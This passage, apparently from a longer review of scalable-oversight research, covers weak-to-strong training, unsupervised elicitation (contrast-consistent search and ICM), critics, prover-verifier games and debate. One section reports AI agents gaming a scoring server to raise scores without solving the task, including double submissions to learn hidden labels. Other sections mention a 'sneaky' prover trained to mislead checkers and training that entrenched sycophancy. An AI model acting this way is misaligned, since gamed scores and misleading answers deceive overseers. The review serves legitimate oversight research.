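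| Everyday reasoning | GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Everyday reasoning | Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method used verified answers that the other methods did not have, but those answers alone do not explain its lead. When the team trained on them without using the classifier to choose labels, PGR was lower on all three benchmarks. On everyday reasoning with the stronger supervisor, for example, PGR was 0.30 without the classifier and 0.45 with it.

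The method's weak point is that the classifier may fail on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. After training on science questions, it was fairly good at predicting what the student knew on other science questions (AUROC 0.89) and on the two reading benchmarks (about 0.8). On school math problems its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so using it on math would replace weak labels with the student's own answers more or less at random. A team can detect this problem in advance by checking the classifier on a few verified examples of each kind of question.

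### Nine AI agents search for better methods

Weak-to-strong training is well suited to automated research because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate. Wen and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. The supervisor was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The test set included comparisons like those in training and others from different benchmarks.

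Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing approaches. They tried training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Their best PGR was 0.23.

The team then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace. The agents could read one another's findings on a forum and share code. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server and get back a PGR. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

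The setup greatly affected the agents' results. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of the training examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' score. Requiring agents to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing also hurt their results. Without this requirement, they tested ideas with small experiments before committing to full training.

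### How two of the methods work

One method, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78 by treating each weak label as evidence that might be wrong. It first prompts the untrained student to pick the better answer, using several wordings and both orders of the two answers, and derives a starting probability from the strength and consistency of the replies. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples, based on the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees. Finally, it combines the starting probability with these error estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

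Suppose the student starts out 80% sure that answer A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. On examples of this kind, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The probability of A is now

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70

The method therefore gives A a probability of 70%, even though the weak label was B. If the supervisor were much more reliable, choosing B 95% of the time when B is better and 5% of the time when A is, the same calculation would give A 17%, and the label would stay B. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then re-estimates the supervisor's errors using the improved student, recalculates the labels and repeats the process once more.

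Another method, Overlap Density, reached 0.75 by discarding half of the examples. It favors examples whose weak label matches the labels of their nearest neighbors in the untrained student's internal representations. It also checks whether a simple classifier can predict the label from those representations, and favors examples in well-populated regions about which the supervisor is moderately sure. Wen and colleagues describe the method as alien, but part of it resembles the theory in which correctly labeled neighbors reveal a wrong label.

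Another method, which scored 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which weak labels to trust. This technique finds a direction in the student's activations that may correspond to truth.

### The shortcuts the agents took

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, making the supervisor unnecessary. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had probably written them, since some models wrote correct programs more often than others.

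Other shortcuts exploited the scoring server. Agents submitted their predictions twice, changing one answer in between, and learned the correct label from whichever version scored higher. They did this for the five test examples they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

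Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

The main result is good evidence that agents can search quickly when a score is available, but weaker evidence that a PGR of 0.97 would hold on new data. The agents could try ideas on the test set as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well, so even legitimate methods may have become tailored to that set. The comparison with the two researchers is also uneven, because the researchers tuned four known approaches, while the agents were free to invent new ones and spent far more hours on the problem.

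### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues therefore took two of the agents' best methods for chat preferences and applied them to math and code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much less accurate on code than on math.

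The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had scored lower than several other methods.

They traced the failure to the first step. The base model had only weak preferences between two answers, and the method needs strong ones to correct a label. In the example above, a student that starts at 50% instead of 80% ends up giving A about 36%, so the label stays B. A student without a preference of its own therefore learns the supervisor's labels.

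This was one trial of one method, and the team asked the base model only for a one-word choice. Letting the model reason before choosing might have produced a stronger signal. Before a full training run, a team considering such a method can test the signal by asking the base model about a small set of verified comparisons and counting how often it is right where the supervisor is wrong.

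## Training on labels the model produces itself

If a model's own judgments are good enough to correct a weak supervisor's labels, a team might not need the supervisor. Unsupervised elicitation tries to do without one, on the theory that true answers are more consistent with each other than false ones. Its two best-known methods are contrast-consistent search, which searches for truth in a model's activations, and internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that the model rates as plausible as a whole.

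### Contrast-consistent search

The answers "yes" and "no" to a clear question can't both be correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this fact to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. The two sets of activations differ most obviously because one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No", so the team subtracted each set's average to remove that difference. The resulting activations should still differ between true and false statements.

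The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. Training pushes down the average of

[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + [ min(p⁺, p⁻) ]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is zero when at least one of them is 0. The method needs both terms because a probe could satisfy the first alone by outputting 0.5 every time, and the second alone by outputting 0 every time. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, its loss is 0.25.

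Suppose the probe instead gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9. Its loss is still 0.05. A probe that gets every answer backwards can have as low a loss as one that gets every answer right, so the method sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't establish which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires labels. They also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that the combined statement falls into must then be the false one. This works only if the probe works on compound statements.

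Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the team started the prompts with absurd answers, such as one saying the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held information that the model's answers no longer reflected. But the results were similar when the prompts started with correct answers, so the drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

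### Other features with the same structure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe could assign probability 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so its loss is zero, even though it ignores whether the answers are correct.

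The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added features to see whether probes would learn those instead. They trained probes on positive and negative movie reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they put either "Banana" or "Shed" at random after each review, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to separate the two added words perfectly.

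In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and her opinion was again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion. The team acknowledged that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice, but that can't explain the results of a third experiment, in which the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the test question. It only showed her answering earlier questions correctly, except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

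A standard statistical method that ignores consistency made much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search, so the consistency term may contribute little. Later methods could add more logical requirements, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because another person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They also disagree with Burns's suggestion that a model would contain so few features that behave like truth that people could examine them all. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

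### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) works with labels instead of activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label a whole dataset, and scored each possible set of labels by

U = α · Σ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples ) − I

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the base model gives that label after reading the other labeled examples. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognizes. I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

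The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and if answer A is better than answer B, B can't be better than A. Without this term, the model could label every claim "true", which would make each label very easy to predict from the others.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- A: lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying.
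- C: cheating on code tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on code tests.

A and B contradict each other if they have the same label, and so do C and D. The table scores four ways to label the claims, using invented probabilities and α set to 1.

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
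|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −1.43 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −4.82 |

The first row scores best because its labels follow the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second row reverses every label and is just as consistent, but it scores lower because the model was trained on a great deal of text in which "true" means true. This difference lets ICM identify which of two opposite labelings is the right way round, which contrast-consistent search cannot do.

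A real dataset has far too many possible labelings to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent way of labeling the two examples and choose the one with the best score.
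5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2 until the dataset has labels.

Suppose the search has reached the bottom row of the table and picks claim D. The model gives D's current label, "false", a probability of only 0.3, so the search changes it to "true". C and D are now both labeled true, which is a contradiction. The two consistent options are to label C true and D false again, which scores −4.82, or to label C false and D true, which scores −0.42. The search chooses the second option, which is the top row of the table.

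Step 5 sometimes accepts a worse score so that the search doesn't get stuck. It keeps a change that lowers the score by one point about 90% of the time at the starting temperature of 10, but only about 46% of the time after 1,000 steps.

Step 4 matters because the penalty for contradictions can be too weak by itself. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, which in this example would give the all-true labels a score of −12.3, higher than the correct labels' −21.1. They found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in real data, so the search also repairs them directly.

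### Results on benchmarks and on two unusual tasks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned or prompted Llama 3.1 base models with labels from ICM, then compared them with the same models using other labels. The table gives accuracy on test questions. The last column shows the contrast-consistent search probe with the better of its two possible signs.

| Task | Labels from the dataset | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Probe |
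|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not tested |

The dataset's labels are ground truth in every row except Alpaca's, where each label is one crowd worker's opinion. The Alpaca test answers are majority votes of four people, so ICM's lead there means only that its labels predicted the majority better than labels from single workers did.

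ICM's labels gave clearly better results than equally inaccurate labels that the team made by adding random errors to correct ones. This suggests that ICM's results weren't simply due to the models tolerating some wrong labels. ICM also worked fairly well when all of its starting labels were wrong, because the search could revise them later.

The blog task comes closest to the situation ICM is meant for, in which a model knows more than its overseers. Each question paired a post by a man with one by a woman, and the team knew the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. Five experienced readers who did not know the answers were right only about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, and their labels for 48 training pairs were 53.8% accurate. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the true answers. The team chose the task to measure an ability that people lack, not to have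 models guess anyone's gender.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model has its own idea of a good poem and nothing in the unlabeled poems could reveal this person's taste. ICM can find a concept only if it is already salient to the model.

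### An assistant trained without human labels

The original search needs every labeled example to fit into one prompt, which is impractical for long conversations. For these, Wen and colleagues split the data into several parts, fine-tuned a model on the labels of all parts but one, and had it relabel the remaining part. They did this for each part and then repeated the process. When two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was more confident in.

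They used this version with the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant over 250,000 attempts at math, coding and other instructions. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model built on high-quality human labels. A production-grade reward model based on Claude Opus 4 gave the two assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, where the team suspects that the human labels were especially good.

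That average depends on another model's judgment, so it doesn't establish that the two assistants were equally truthful. A direct test of the reward models was less favorable to ICM. On a benchmark of preferred answers, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most reward models were close to chance, while Sonnet 4 trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels had been slightly better than the human ones. Good human labels evidently still gave the stronger model useful information that its own labels lacked.

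People also wrote the description of what to look for. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the project summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, acknowledges that the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves and does not replace human input of this kind. Someone also has to check that the model understands a word such as "harmless" as intended.

### Simpler methods and failed reproductions

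In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. They left out mutual predictability, the most expensive part, and tried cheaper methods on the same datasets:

- Show the model a few examples with random labels, which at least makes the task and the form of the answer clear.
- Ask the model for labels directly, remove contradictions by keeping the most confident answer, and fine-tune on the result.
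- Ask the model for labels, put them into the next prompt as examples, and ask again. This is known as bootstrapping.

These methods performed nearly as well as training on ground truth. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of its score with correctly labeled examples. Removing contradictions and fine-tuning nearly matched ground truth on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. On the blog task, one round of bootstrapping matched prompting with correct labels.

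Part of the reason is that the models were better to begin with than they had seemed. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% on the blog task with no examples, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%, though they were not sure that the prompt explained the whole difference. With correct examples they got about 78%, which left little room for any method to improve the result.

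Ground-truth labels also looked better when there were more of them. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labeled examples as the original experiments used. With the full datasets, fine-tuning on the correct labels gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the full datasets.

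They also found that some of the answers may have leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and several of the suggested answers name wrong cities. The consistency rule allowed two answers to have the same label only if they really were both true or both false, so the search had to label all of these answers true or all of them false. The rule could group them this way only because it drew on the answer key. If the model recognized one answer as wrong, it got the others right too. "All false" was also the more plausible choice, because several cities can't all be the biggest.

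When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those in their paper, and other researchers reported similar problems. As in weak-to-strong training, a team would need verified labels to know when to stop.

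The search also takes a lot of compute. Each step runs the model once for every example labeled so far, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the compute needed. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei did get ICM to work in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which applied it to moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With four open models, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on one benchmark. On most tasks in another, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels matched models fine-tuned on human labels. So the collapse isn't inevitable. But these benchmarks treat crowd workers' answers as correct, and a model that had learned only to predict common opinion would do very well on them.

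Bootstrapping is the sensible place to start for a team that wants to try unsupervised elicitation. But these experiments all used fairly tidy data, and Canavan and colleagues found that no method was reliable when the data had misleading features, very unequal numbers of true and false examples, or questions without an answer.

### What agreement can establish

Agreement among a model's answers is good evidence against careless and unrelated errors. This is clearest in reinforcement learning by majority vote, where a model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for giving its most frequent answer. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 12 points from a related method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a solution reaching the majority answer.

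It seems odd that a model could learn from answers it already gives. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by looking at many problems together. Each training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems. Correct labels tend to push the model in a shared direction, while unrelated mistakes push it in all directions and largely cancel out. If each label is wrong independently with probability ε, the average change is

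(1 − 2ε) × the change that correct labels would produce

When 30% of labels are wrong at random, training moves the model in the same direction as correct labels would, but only 0.4 times as far. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, the model no longer moved in the right direction. On math problems, the errors in majority-vote labels were as unrelated as random errors in all five models they tested, but a model trained on correct labels still did better.

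Errors may be less scattered on harder questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. It also describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes that answer more frequent and the next vote more lopsided. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training by majority vote can raise accuracy at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

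Training for consistency can also strengthen bad behavior that is consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven such methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy. When a method picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the outcome depends on whether bad answers tend to score higher than good ones. A team can check this on a small verified sample before training.

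Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the information in self-made labels comes from pretraining. A search for coherent answers finds the set that is most likely under the base model, and their theory gives a better guarantee of accuracy the closer the model's probabilities are to the process that produces right answers. Searching for coherence can expose some falsehoods. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately misleading solutions to math problems. A very small model rated the misleading solutions as more plausible individually, but the honest ones were more coherent across related problems.

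A mistaken theory can fit the answers to many problems, while a lie invented for one problem is unlikely to fit the answers to others. Suppose a base model has learned mostly from people who believed that bad air from marshes causes fever, and it has to label three claims: people who live near marshes get more fevers, marsh air causes fever, and closing the windows at night helps to prevent it. Labeling all three true creates no contradiction, and each label makes the others easier to predict. The first and third claims are correct, because the mosquitoes that spread the fever breed in marshes and closed windows keep them out. The right answer is to label only the second claim false, but that will be coherent for a model only if it has learned something about the real cause.

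More consistency checks would not help here, because people who hold a theory usually apply it consistently. The readers in the blog experiment never contradicted themselves but were wrong about 40% of the time. A human simulator could pass every such check by reporting what people believe.

ICM's high score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, doesn't resolve this worry. The questions have known answers, and the model was probably trained on many texts that correct the mistakes. If an error is so widely shared that nobody has corrected it, the labels the model rates most coherent are likely to repeat it, even if the model has the facts needed to recognize it.

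## Helping overseers judge with AI critics and debate

People who share a mistake will often drop it once someone shows them what is wrong with it. If an AI critic or a debate between two models can show overseers their mistakes in this way, the overseers can verify cases they would otherwise get wrong. Labels on those cases favor a direct translator over a human simulator.

### Critics that point out flaws

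A critic is a model that reads an answer and describes what may be wrong with it. The overseer checks those points and decides on the label. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticize.

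In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic to review code written by ChatGPT. To produce programs with known faults, contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described them. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. The team could adjust how often this happened by sampling many critiques and choosing among them using a reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage the critique flagged. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

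The right setting for a critic depends on how quickly overseers can dismiss a false alarm. Suppose a critic finds 30 of 40 bugs and invents 10 at one setting, and finds 36 and invents 60 at another. If an overseer can test each alarm in a minute by running the program, the second setting is better. If each alarm takes an expert an hour, finding the six extra bugs takes 56 more hours. An overseer who can't tell real flaws from invented ones will mark some correct answers wrong.

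### Using a weaker model as the critic

A team may have no critic as capable as the model it wants to supervise. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker critic is still useful. They proposed that a critic unable to solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the problem's conditions, and the stronger model can then use its own knowledge to correct the answer.

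In this procedure, the strong model answers a question, the weak model writes a critique, and the strong model revises its answer after reading the critique. The table compares this with the strong model answering alone. In the last column, a question counts as correct if any of 16 final answers was right.

| Test | Strong and weak model | One final answer | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
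| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| Competition math (AIME) | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

The weak math model solved only 40% of the problems on its first attempt, so a critic apparently doesn't need to be good at the task. But the improvement in math was two problems out of 60. In science, most of the improvement is in the last column, which rewards variety. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 99% on that measure, and a critique would raise the score just by making the model change its answer more often.

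Jin and colleagues also reused single critiques across many answers. They chose some helpful critiques, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and some harmful ones, which had done the reverse. In science, 16 attempts reached 92.4% with a helpful critique and 83.3% with a harmful one, the latter slightly below the model alone. On IFEval, however, even harmful critiques led to 88.0%, ten points above the model alone. Much of that gain probably came from the chance to revise, but the team did not test revision without a critique.

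They then trained the strong model to improve without the critic's help:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question. The weak model critiques each one, and the strong model revises it.
2. The team keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful.
3. Training moves the strong model's behavior without the critique closer to its behavior with it.
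4. The updated model writes new answers, with new mistakes for the critic to find, and the process repeats.

Step 3 works on the original answer, one token at a time. Training pushes down the sum, over all positions t in the answer, of

KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the question, f is the critique, y₍<t₎ is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far the first set of next-token probabilities is from the second. Suppose an answer treats a chemical reaction as one-way, and the critique advises checking whether it can run backward. At the point where the answer says the acid reacts "completely", the model might give that word a probability of 70% without the critique and 10% with it. Training lowers the 70%, so the model becomes less likely to make the mistake when no critic is present.

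The next table shows average accuracy over eight attempts per question.

| Test | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 121 science questions | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The improvement in following instructions lasted. In science, accuracy moved up and down and ended about one point above where it began.

Step 2 is the larger problem for hard-to-check cases because it requires knowing which revised answers are correct. A team with that knowledge could train on the correct answers directly, and Jin and colleagues did not report how well that would have worked. Their results support using weak critics to get more out of questions with verified answers. Without verified answers, a team would need another way to tell good critiques from misleading ones.

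### Splitting an answer into small checks

Another way to help overseers is to give them less to check at one time. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when a person can safely accept a claim after a series of small checks.

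One of their examples is an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and violates at least one, then checking one at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J. After k independent random checks, the chance of missing it is at most

(1 − 1/J)ᵏ

If one of 20 requirements conflicts, five random checks, with repeats allowed, miss it 77% of the time. The organizer would need 59 such checks to bring that below 5%, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements. Random checks save work only when a false claim fails a large share of them.

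Matrix multiplication has this property. To test a claim that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, even if someone chose the error to avoid detection. Five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 1 in 32. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the five checks take about 15 million multiplications, while recomputing the product in the usual way takes a billion.

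More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may answer a question badly or the person may make a mistake. If 98% of checks go right, a true claim passes all of them about 90% of the time when there are five checks, but only about 30% of the time when there are 59. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for two figures before a review begins: how often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

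Nobody knows how to calculate the first figure for a research plan. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on ordinary arguments, by Saunders and others, that is also discouraging. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Some flaws also come from how the steps relate to each other. For example, ten safety papers could each pass a separate review even though they all rest on the same untested assumption.

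### Training models to write checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to make the answers themselves easier to check. When they trained a model only to get school math problems right, its solutions became harder for people to check. They then added a small verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and trained larger models, called provers, against it. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then learned from both provers' solutions.

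As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the process also produced a model skilled at misleading them. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. The training also needed ground truth to assign rewards, so a team could use it only on problems with known answers and hope that the clearer style carries over to other problems.

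### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models compete for a judge's approval. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and whatever the winner gains, the other loses. The models can be copies of each other. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one.

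Suppose a judge has to decide whether a charity spent more than $1 million on travel. The charity's books list 10,000 travel payments, and the judge has time to look at only one receipt. Alice falsely puts the total at $1.2 million, and Bob truthfully puts it at $900,000. Bob asks Alice to split the payments into ten groups of 1,000 and give a total for each. Her totals have to add up to $1.2 million, so at least one is too high. Bob picks a group whose total is too high and asks Alice to split it into ten groups of 100, and again at least one total is too high. Two more rounds bring them to a single payment, which Alice puts at $9,000, and the judge looks at the receipt and sees that it was $900.

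The judge has caught the lie by reading one receipt and checking four short sums. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could have chosen any groups he liked, and the receipt at the end would have proved her right.

Irving and colleagues described the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes deciding who can force a win in certain board games. A full analysis of such a game would have to cover an enormous number of positions, but the judge needs to follow only the one line of play on which the debaters disagree. Real models do not argue perfectly, so this result describes what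 debate could achieve under ideal conditions.

The 2018 paper included a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six pixels of a picture named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

### How much debate helps judges

In the first debate experiments with language, judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. Brief debates between people did not help them. In a later study by Michael and colleagues (2023), skilled human debaters quoted from the story over several rounds, and judges were right 84% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time with consultancy, where a single speaker argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

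Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Without help, a weaker model choosing between two answers was right 48% of the time, and people 60%. With debate, these figures rose to 76% and 88%. Judges also became more accurate when the team made both debaters more persuasive, which suggests that the added persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent.

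In these experiments the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, so debate helped partly by showing the judge the right quotations. Overseers of advanced models will often have all the evidence and still be unable to judge it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a hidden text, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

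In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict these results. They used programming contests and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, and showed the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, a strong model gave an answer and defended it. In debate, a critic also read the answer and said whether it agreed. No model had to defend a position it did not hold, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than in earlier studies.

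The table shows how well each model solved the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's verdicts. Macro-F1, the score for the verdicts, gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 14.0 points |
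| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 points |
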